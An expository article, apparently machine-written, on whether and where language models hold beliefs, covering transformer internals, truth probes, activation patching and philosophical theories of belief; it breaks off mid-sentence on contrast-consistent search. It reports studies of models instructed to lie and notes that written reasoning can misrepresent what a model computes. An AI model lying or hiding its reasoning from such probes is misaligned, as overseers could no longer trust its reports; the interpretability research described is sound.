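# Locating a language model's beliefs in its internal representations

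## What a belief is and what there is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Chatbots produce whole answers by repeating that step. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and some use those numbers to find out what the model takes to be true. Their motive is partly practical, since a model can contradict itself when its instructions change. The work also raises the older philosophical questions of what a belief is and whether it has to be located anywhere.

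A language model that says Paris is the capital of France may deny it when instructed to lie. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) studied this behavior in Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat, using easy true-or-false questions on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. With prompts to answer honestly, the model could get more than 95% of the questions right. With the best prompts to lie, it often got fewer than 5% right. Random guessing would score about 50%, so to be wrong this reliably the model must first estimate whether a statement is true and then negate the result. Something to do with Paris and France therefore stays the same inside the model whether or not it is told to lie. Identifying it requires some knowledge of the model's parts.

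### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". The model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in large models can run to more than ten thousand. Each vector then passes through the layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads the vector and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

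$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

*h* with subscript ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Attn is the output of the layer's attention heads, *h′* is the stream after that output is added, and MLP is the output of the feed-forward layer. The formula omits a rescaling step. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all components up to that point, so researchers can examine what a single component contributed.

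Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each token, a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one token matches the key at an earlier token, the more of that earlier token's value the head copies. At "France", heads can bring in information from "Paris" and "capital", so that the vector there comes to reflect the whole sentence. In a model of this kind, heads cannot copy information from later tokens to earlier ones, so the vector at "Paris", the first word, cannot contain anything about the words that follow. A state that represents the full claim can exist only from "France" onwards.

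The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to give it more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. In Barez and colleagues' rough description, attention moves and combines information across tokens, while feed-forward layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

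After the last layer *L* the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step compactly:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

LN is the rescaling step, the matrix *W_U* gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "Paris is the capital of", a good model gives "France" a high probability and "banana" almost none. Only the stream at the last token enters the formula. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) conclude from this, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, that the model must somehow move everything relevant to the next token into that single vector.

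The matrices contain the weights, which are learned in training and then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The vectors are activations, which the network computes anew for each text.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced the Paris fact through these parts, using prompts of the form "The capital of France is". They mainly studied GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Two late attention heads copy the name of the country to the last token. Decoding the residual stream layer by layer shows "France" becoming prominent at layer 9 and "Paris" overtaking it at layer 10. They attribute most of that switch to a deep feed-forward layer, which adds a component pointing toward the answer. But one of the two heads yields some capitals when applied directly to the vector for a country's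 name, so part of the recall happens inside a component that seems mainly to copy. They report the same broad steps in models up to Llama-2 7B, which is still small by current standards.

### What changes when the model lies

The weights are identical in the honest run and the lying run, since only the prompt differs. That answers the question about Paris in one sense, but it doesn't help anyone detect the lie.

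The activations are more informative. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements under honest and lying instructions. For each instruction, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at each layer. This difference gives a truth direction, along which the activations for true and false statements separate. They then compared the honest and lying directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. When true and false statements first separate, the two directions are roughly parallel. From about layer 9, the lying direction gradually turns away from the honest one, becoming perpendicular to it and then nearly opposite in the later layers. The pattern held across a wide range of instruction wordings.

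Campbell and colleagues had found something similar in the older and larger model. They trained probes, small separate classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones in the honest run, then tested them on the lying run. Many probes still worked in the early-to-middle layers, with accuracies of up to 90%, but after about layer 23 many fell far below chance, to as low as 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy still separates true statements from false ones, but it mostly labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

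Both groups also used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another to see what changes. Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of 46 attention heads, 0.9% of the total, from the honest run into the lying run. Accuracy on science questions rose from about 4% to 83%. The same patch worked on most other subjects, though accuracy stayed below 50% on inventions and chemical elements. Yang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, from lying to honest, and found that a handful of heads in the middle layers shifted both the answer and the truth direction. They note that this suggests the rotation and the lie have a common cause, but does not establish that the rotation produces the lie.

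The early separation could be the model's belief and the late reversal the lie, but the reversal could also just reflect the word the model is about to write. A model instructed to lie is about to write "False" when the statement is true. If the late activations mostly encode that word, the direction would flip for that reason alone, and the late layers would contain no separate representation of whether the statement about France is true. The early difference between true and false statements shows that the early layers contain information about truth. Whether that information amounts to a belief depends on what a belief is.

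### Belief, standing and occurrent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. The thing taken to be true is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. In what follows, a belief is a state in which a system takes a proposition to be true, or true to some degree, and which guides what the system does. The word implies neither doubt nor strong conviction. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

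Under this definition, a model needs more than a representation of a topic to have a belief about it. When a model processes the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", its activations may well represent Paris, France and the relation between them, but the model need not take anything to be true. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) treats finding a concept and finding a belief as separate tasks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about interpreting AI systems by their beliefs and goals. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to tell how they combine into a proposition, and knowing the proposition is not enough to tell whether the system believes it, aims at it or merely supposes it for the sake of argument.

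People are not thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief, and they call a belief occurrent while it is active, for instance while someone is using it to answer a question. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode standing beliefs and its activations would encode occurrent ones. On this view, the model has the standing belief about Paris even when nobody is using the model, and a prompt about France makes the belief occurrent. This would also explain how at least the standing belief survives the instruction to lie.

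The suggestion is a useful first approximation, but some cases don't fit it neatly. Suppose a user mentions that her company has moved to Lyon. The model can use this information twenty pages later, although its weights contain nothing about the company. In between, the information behaves rather like a standing belief, but it is stored only in the text and the activations the text produces.

A different problem is that some beliefs are never stored. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes, in a sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, but the mind is unlikely to store each of these separately. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit or implicit, and a common proposal is that they are whatever a thinker can quickly derive from what is stored. Similarly, a model may reliably deny that Paris is the capital of Peru without having any weights that store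 that particular fact.

### Three theories of belief

Representationalists hold that, in the central cases, believing something is having an internal state with that content that plays the right role, such as being available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. Jerry Fodor, one of its best-known defenders, set three conditions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply to AI systems in *AI Wellbeing*. The states must be capable of being true or false, they must have causal powers, and the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. For a representationalist, looking inside the network is the obvious way to settle what a model believes. The role matters as much as the content, so even if a probe can read the truth about Paris from a vector,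 the model must also use that vector. Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as requirements along these lines.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France is disposed to agree when others say so, to act as if it were true, and to be surprised by evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the view with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on in his head. The lying model is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because it stops agreeing when the prompt changes. People who conceal their opinions, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who privately condemns Stalin's purges, raise the same problem. Many later dispositionalists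 reply by also counting private dispositions, such as the disposition to draw conclusions silently. The nearest equivalent in a model would be dispositions to enter certain internal states. No component of the network would then be the belief, though looking inside could provide evidence about the pattern of dispositions.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if crediting it with beliefs and desires makes good sense of its behavior. Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. For the model that gets fewer than 5% of easy questions right, the simplest interpretation is that it has true beliefs about the answers and aims to contradict them, and an interpreter can conclude this without examining the network's internals. Sometimes two incompatible interpretations fit equally well, and both philosophers accept that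 there may then be no fact about which is correct. Interpretationists differ on whether the interpreter may use evidence beyond behavior. Davidson's interpreter has only behavior. David Lewis, who took up the same project in 1974, allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, and Chalmers extends this to the weights and activations of an AI system. An interpretationist of Lewis's kind can use interpretability research without expecting it to find a belief in one place.

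The same model can therefore have beliefs under one theory and lack them under another. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider internal representations and dispositions to act separately. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

Herrmann and Levinstein favor looking inside the model, and their reason does not depend on any one theory of belief. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings or be assumed to care about them. Its weights and activations, however, can be inspected and altered in ways that a brain cannot. Their point about behavior is weaker now that models also work as agents that plan and act, since an interpreter has more behavior to infer beliefs from, but their point about access still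 holds.

### Where a belief might be

Researchers have proposed several candidates for the state, component, process or system that carries a belief. Some of these candidates are compatible. For example, a fact could be stored in the weights, moved to the last token by attention heads, and represented there as a position along a direction in activation space.

- The weights are the natural candidate for standing beliefs. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers altered a middle layer of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there.

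- One activation vector, the residual stream at a particular token and layer, could carry an occurrent belief. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replaced such vectors one at a time in a run on a false statement with those from a run on a true one, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". One group of influential vectors probably encodes the place the statement is about, and another already encodes the model's answer. The authors hypothesize that a group between them stores the truth of the statement.

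- A direction, or a subspace made up of a few directions, is a narrower candidate than a whole vector. The same truth direction serves for statements about Paris and about chemical elements, so it could at most mark a statement as true. What the statement is about would have to come from elsewhere in the activations. Barez and colleagues add a caution from work on how models refuse requests: finding one direction that steers a behavior does not show that it is the only representation involved.

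- A single attention head could be decisive where sources of information compete. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reports tests of whether individual heads push a model toward the capital it has memorized or toward a different one given in the text. Such a head might settle which answer wins without storing either, and its authors note that it may have other jobs as well.

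- A process over several layers, tokens or components could carry a belief that none of them carries alone. Researchers describe such processes as circuits, meaning the subset of a network's parts and connections that together produce a behavior. In the experiments of *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a lying model used the formatting tokens between the question and its answer as a kind of scratchpad. Disabling components in layers 1 to 15 there often made it revert to the truth, and the last token read the result at around layer 13. The same pattern did not appear when the model was telling the truth.

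- The whole system is the candidate that best suits dispositionalists and interpretationists. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the answers to new prompts, without assigning it to any component. The system can also extend beyond the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that combine a language model with a file of memories in plain English, and for these they take the best candidate for a belief to be a sentence written in the file.

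## Tests an internal state must pass to count as a belief

Many of a network's internal states differ between true and false statements, and most of them are probably not beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for identifying those that are: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are looking for something like an internal tag that marks a sentence as true, false or likely to some degree and affects what the model writes.

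Researchers look inside the network partly because behavior provides little evidence and partly because models are easy to experiment on. A model without added memory starts every conversation in the same state, so researchers can run the same sentence twice, change a single activation the second time, and attribute any difference in the output probabilities to that change. Looking inside also has practical uses. A model that screens job applicants might reject someone because of race or gender but give a respectable justification, and nobody would discover this by reading the justification.

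A state can meet these criteria to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. No threshold separates beliefs from everything else. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) graded large models on all four criteria and reported strong accuracy but only moderate coherence.

### The four criteria

Accuracy means that a probe's readings of the state are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If the readings are degrees of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein want researchers to score them with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. In its usual form, this penalizes a credence of *x* by (1 − *x*)² if the statement is true and by *x*² if it is false. Someone whose real credence is *p* therefore expects a penalty of

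$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2$$

This is smallest when *x* equals *p*, so nobody can gain by reporting a credence higher or lower than their own.

Accuracy is a requirement because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. One could object that a false belief can still be reasonable. For example, a model might be quite reasonable in believing falsehoods that someone had put throughout its training text. Herrmann and Levinstein find this position tenable, but they think reasonableness is too hard to test because it is difficult to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the high-quality internet.

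Accuracy can only be tested on questions with settled answers. This excludes questions such as whether humans have free will, although a model's view on such questions is often what people most want to know. Even among settled facts, truth coincides with many other properties, so a probe trained only for accuracy may track one of those instead. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested such a probe, developed by Azaria and Mitchell. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

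Coherence means that the readings fit together. If they are degrees of belief, they should obey the laws of probability, so the credences in a statement and its negation should add up to one. Rewording a sentence should not change the reading. A probe that can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read the two joined by "and". Without some coherence, it would be hard to say what the model believes. For example, if the readings indicated strong belief that seven is larger than two and strong doubt that two is smaller than seven, we could not use them to determine which number the model believes is larger.

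Researchers can test whether a model's credences are coherent without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence to search for beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann found the resulting method fragile. This is partly because a state can be coherent without tracking the truth. In an imaginary world exactly like ours except that Lyon is the capital of France, the true statements would also be consistent with one another, so no coherence test could distinguish a state that tracks them from one that tracks the truth about our world.

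Models, like people, are unlikely to be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact probabilistic coherence in the models tested. It treats coherence as a reference point for measuring departures, much as Herrmann and Levinstein intend the criterion.

Uniformity means that the same representation, read in the same way, marks truth across subjects. A state that marked truth for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail this test. So would a direction in activation space with one end that meant "true" for some subjects and "false" for others, because researchers would have to know the subject before interpreting it. Uniformity would let researchers train a probe on settled facts and then use it on questions whose answers they do not know.

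The evidence that truth directions are consistent across different kinds of statements is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the truth direction can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found consistent truth directions in some models but not all, with more capable models doing better. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the directions are reliable mainly when a model recalls facts, and fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results to judge a statement.

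Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because it ensures that a representation is useful to researchers. Whether a representation meets it depends on the researchers' tools. Suppose a model evaluates "A and B" by first evaluating A and B separately, so that the result for the whole sentence appears in a later layer than the results for its parts. A probe fixed at one layer could not read all the results in a uniform way, but a method that predicted the right layer for each kind of sentence could. The same state could therefore fail the criterion with one method and pass it with a later one, without any change in the model. This seems acceptable for a standard of measurement, but it makes uniformity weak evidence about whether the model has beliefs. A model that fails may still track the truth in a piecemeal way, in which case it has no single state that researchers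 could call its belief.

A state passes the use test if the model tends to rely on it, in a role appropriate to belief, when computing its output. Suppose a user about to walk out into the rain asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter finds the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and pushes it toward false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was probably using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state fails the test however well a probe can read it, unless the model is now relying on another copy of the same information.

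Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If an experimenter changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on the rest of the model's internal state. For example, more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write very different things. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests for use without examining the network's internals. It asks a model for its beliefs and its decisions in separate conversations and checks whether they agree, which it presents as a version of the use criterion.

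### A state that misses the word "not"

An imaginary example shows how the criteria work together. Suppose a probe reads the residual stream at the end of a sentence and gives these credences:

| Sentence | Truth | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | 0.95 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | false | 0.95 |
| Paris is the capital of Peru | false | 0.05 |
| Paris is not the capital of Peru | true | 0.05 |

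The state appears very accurate if it is tested only on affirmative sentences, but it gets just half of the four sentences right. Its average Brier penalty is about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. The state also fails the central test of coherence, which requires the credences in a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. They add up to 1.9 for France and 0.1 for Peru. The state might still pass an easier test, which requires the same reading for a paraphrase such as "France's capital is Paris".

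The probe could do well on uniformity. If the same direction gives the same pattern for animals and chemical elements, the probe works the same way on both subjects, including in its mistakes.

The use criterion is the most informative here. To apply it, an experimenter could push the state toward "true" and then ask the model whether the sentence is correct. If the state represents the truth of the whole sentence, the push should make the model more likely to say yes to all four sentences. But the state might instead represent the truth of the claim without the "not", while another part of the network handles negation. The push should then make a yes more likely for the affirmative sentences and less likely for the negated ones. In that case, the researchers would have found something belief-like but matched it to the wrong proposition. They should instead interpret it as a belief that Paris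 is the capital of France, whichever sentence the model is processing.

The state might register only that "Paris", "capital" and "France" often occur together. "France is the capital of Paris" contains the same words but is false, so a high reading for that sentence would count against calling the state a belief.

### Representing something and believing it

Herrmann and Levinstein's list overlaps with an earlier set of conditions for representation in general, for example whether a model represents a word as a noun. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers the activations at one place in a network across all the inputs of a task. These activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

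- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and proposes ways to test them. For information, the relevant quantity is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

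*H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the property *Z* before the activations *h* are known, and *H(Z | h)* is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right labels, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the statements in a test are true, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If a probe then has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a statement is true. A high loss is only weak evidence that the activations lack this information, since a better probe might exist.

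An experimenter tests whether a model uses information about a property by removing that information from the activation, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read it, so the intervention has to hide it from every plausible probe. Leaving everything else alone is also difficult, because one vector carries several properties at once. When a model fills in the verb in "The man with the children … at us", the same activations may carry whether each noun is singular or plural, and trying to erase this information for one noun could damage it for the other.

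The misrepresentation condition requires that an internal state can be wrong, so that the state can be used to explain a model's failures. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model's internal state can be wrong about the word.

Harding's information condition corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition, and the two use conditions largely match. Harding's list has no general counterpart to their coherence and uniformity conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein regard Harding's misrepresentation condition as redundant, since any state that marks statements as true could mark a false one as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain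 success or failure by themselves. The possibility of error still matters when researchers apply the criteria. If a probe classifies a false statement as true, the probe may have failed or the model may believe the statement. An accuracy score counts both as errors, and only a test of use could distinguish them.

States other than beliefs can meet some of these conditions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to internal states associated with emotions. It finds the strongest evidence for use and some evidence for coherence. Accuracy has no direct analogue for these states, because an emotion such as fear can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation but not true or false.

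In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) think that belief requires more of a connection to truth than a record of being right. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective just because it is false. Someone who wrongly believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen, while someone who only imagines it has not.

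Some argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because a belief is supposed to be true, while the model's internal states are only supposed to help it predict the next token. If a simplified and partly false picture of the world produced the best predictions, its falsehood would not be a defect. The same argument applies to coherence. The internet contradicts itself, so a model that contradicts itself may be reproducing its training text correctly.

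Further training in which human raters reward truthful answers can give a model's internal states the function of being truthful, and so make them beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera could have a similar effect by making the states responsive to the world. So could training it on text that someone has deliberately selected for its truth, though text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they think is true, which weakens the argument from human feedback.

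Herrmann and Levinstein respond to a related argument, that a system trained to predict text cannot really know anything. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some areas because it helps, so a text predictor could track the truth too. This does not fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that such a model might contain an accurate picture of the world and deny only that the picture is supposed to be accurate. The two groups disagree about whether a state's purpose, as well as what it does, determines whether it is a belief. If purpose counts, two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs because they were trained differently, and no probe or intervention could detect the difference. The definition of belief as a state that takes a proposition to be true and guides behavior does not require a particular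 training history. The dispute mostly concerns models before fine-tuning, since the chatbots people use have been fine-tuned.

### Near neighbors of belief

A state can distinguish true from false statements about settled facts because it tracks a property that usually accompanies truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable" as examples. Researchers can separate some of these properties from truth by choosing statements on which they differ. To test for the first, they could use a popular misconception that the model reliably corrects. The state should indicate "true" if it tracks popularity and "false" if it tracks what the model takes to be true. To test for the second, a user could mention that her company has moved to Lyon, which the model may take to be true although no website confirms it.

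Combining statements can also help distinguish a representation of truth from one of majority opinion. If two statements are true, their conjunction is true as well. But if 60% of people believe each statement, as few as 20% may believe both. Most tests use well-known facts, which don't reveal this difference because nearly everyone believes all of them.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) suggests that a state that seems to track truth may instead track what experts widely believe. This alternative is harder to rule out because the people who build a test usually rely on expert opinion to decide which statements to label true, so the labels hardly distinguish the two. An experimenter might learn more by using a story in which the experts are mistaken and checking whether the state matches the experts' opinion or the facts of the story.

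Friedman and Duede worry mainly about acceptance, which means treating a proposition as a premise in reasoning and action, whether or not one believes it. In Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, a lawyer accepts in court that her client is innocent although the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. Belief is usually less flexible. Someone who believes that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun doesn't normally stop believing it when the context changes.

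Acceptances also affect what a system does, occur across many subjects and have to be somewhat coherent, so a state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and be an acceptance rather than a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by varying the situation. Beliefs should change with the evidence but not with the practical stakes alone, while acceptances can change with the stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish the two. A probe trained on labeled facts learns which activations go with "true", and a list of facts about cities gives the model no reason to accept what it does not believe. They take this as one reason to study behavior across many contexts.

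The use criterion allows a partial reply, because it requires a state to play a role *appropriate to belief*, not merely to affect the output. An experimenter could give a model the lawyer's case and look for a state that marks the client as guilty. If that state is a belief, new evidence such as a solid alibi should change it, but an instruction to argue for the defense should not. The experimenter could then alter the state directly. Changing the model's belief about guilt should affect its confidential advice on whether to accept a plea bargain, while changing what it merely accepts for the trial should mainly affect the closing speech.

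This reply concedes much to Friedman and Duede, since the experiment requires observing behavior in varied situations. But it also gives a reason to examine internal states. On Soter's account, accepting a proposition takes effort, because the person must keep an underlying belief from having its usual effects and redirect their reasoning. Someone who did this perfectly could behave exactly like a person who believes the proposition, and only the internal process would differ. The models instructed to lie show a pattern at least reminiscent of this, in which an early separation of true from false persists despite the instruction and a later separation is reversed. The early state passes the test of remaining stable when the task changes, but those experiments did not test whether it also responds to new evidence.

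Varying the context will not always show whether a state is a belief. Some philosophers think that human beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different beliefs. If models' beliefs are fragmented too, a state that changes with the situation could still be a belief.

### A log of what a system believes

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious use for such states, *thought logging*, in which a second system takes in facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps its environment, and produces a running list of the AI system's attitudes. In his example, the log records that a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

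A complete log of attitudes is probably impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which makes the list infinite. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting users search for what they want to know. He also describes two extensions, a reason log that would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and a mechanism log that would record which internal mechanisms are responsible.

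A mechanism log would require locating each belief, or at least the parts of the network that produce it. For an ordinary log, knowing the location would mainly be a convenience, since the logging system could read one state at each step instead of reinterpreting the whole network, provided that state is fairly uniform. A truth direction would provide only part of a log entry, because the entry must also specify what the model takes to be true. Chalmers points to work by Feng and colleagues, who trained probes to pick out names and countries in a model's activations and another probe to detect which belonged together. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy."

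Even this method finds only the kinds of proposition its designers prepared for. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features that people can often interpret. They are more open-ended, but they mostly yield concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than complete propositions. The reasoning that some models write out before answering comes in full sentences, which would suit a log, but it can be an inaccurate or incomplete account of what the network is doing.

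A log would also have to distinguish a belief from a goal, a supposition or an acceptance with the same content, which requires information about how the model uses the state. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A person's thoughts about water concern H₂O because that is what fills the lakes and rivers around them. If the same holds for AI systems, a logging system could locate a belief exactly and still, in some cases, need information about the environment to identify what the belief is about. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" would often be enough.

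## Decoding truth from a model's activations

At each token and layer, the residual stream of a mid-sized language model is a list of about 4,000 numbers. Researchers usually train a probe on these numbers to find out whether they contain an estimate of truth. The details of the training matter because a probe can score well without detecting anything like a belief.

### Training a probe

The experiments in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* follow the usual procedure. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,594 statements, one at a time, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Half were true and half were false. They recorded the residual stream at each statement's final token, a period, because it is the only token at which the attention heads can draw on the whole sentence.

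The choice of layer is less obvious. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, looked for the layer where true and false statements lie farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In LLaMA3-8B this was layer 12. But in *Testing the Limits*, the separation peaked at different layers for different kinds of statement, so the researchers trained a separate probe at every layer.

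The most common classifier is logistic regression. It computes the probability that a statement with activation *h* is true as

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here μ is the average activation over the training statements, and *w* is a vector with one number for each dimension of the activation. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts *w* step by step to reduce the average of the penalty

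$$-\,y \log p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A probe that gives a true statement 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.11. If the statement is false, the same reading costs about 2.3. The vector *w* at the end of training is the truth direction.

A simpler method needs no step-by-step training. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

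$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

To classify a new statement, the researcher checks which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on, measured along *w*.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose one dimension of the activation carries truth plus some interference from sentence length, while another carries sentence length alone. Logistic regression will tend to subtract the second dimension from the first, because this removes the interference and separates the labels better. The difference of means ignores the second dimension if true and false statements have the same average length. Logistic regression may therefore classify more accurately, but its direction includes a component unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalized to new datasets as well as other probes did,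 and that their directions had more influence on the model's output.

The next step is to test the probe on statements it has not seen. *Testing the Limits* trained on 1,116 of the statements about cities and kept 478 for testing. Testing on unseen statements is essential when activations have more dimensions than there are training statements. With 1,116 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training statements perfectly, even if their labels are random. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, also had fewer training examples than dimensions. They repeated some of their experiments using only the 100 directions along which the activations varied most, and their conclusions held.

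A random split is a fairly easy test, because the test statements look just like the training statements. Bürger and colleagues therefore trained on five topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested on a sixth.

A probe can also pass a held-out test by learning the task itself instead of reading an answer the model has computed. Researchers can check for this with a control task, which keeps the statements but replaces the truth labels with arbitrary ones that the model is unlikely to compute. For example, they could toss a coin for each country and label every statement about Peru "heads" and every statement about France "tails". A probe can label new statements about Peru correctly only by memorizing which label goes with each country. If it scores 90% on truth and 55% on the control, most of its success on truth probably comes from the activations. If it scores 90% on both,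 its score on truth is weak evidence about what the model represents. Classifiers with more layers are better at memorizing, which is one reason to prefer linear ones.

### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe on labels requires people who know the correct answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid using labels by searching for a direction in the model's activations that has the logical properties truth should have.

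Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", and record the model's activation for both versions. Exactly one version is true, but the method uses no labels showing which. The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the answer word itself. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.

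A probe of the same form as logistic regression then gives each version a probability. Writing *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version, training minimizes the average of

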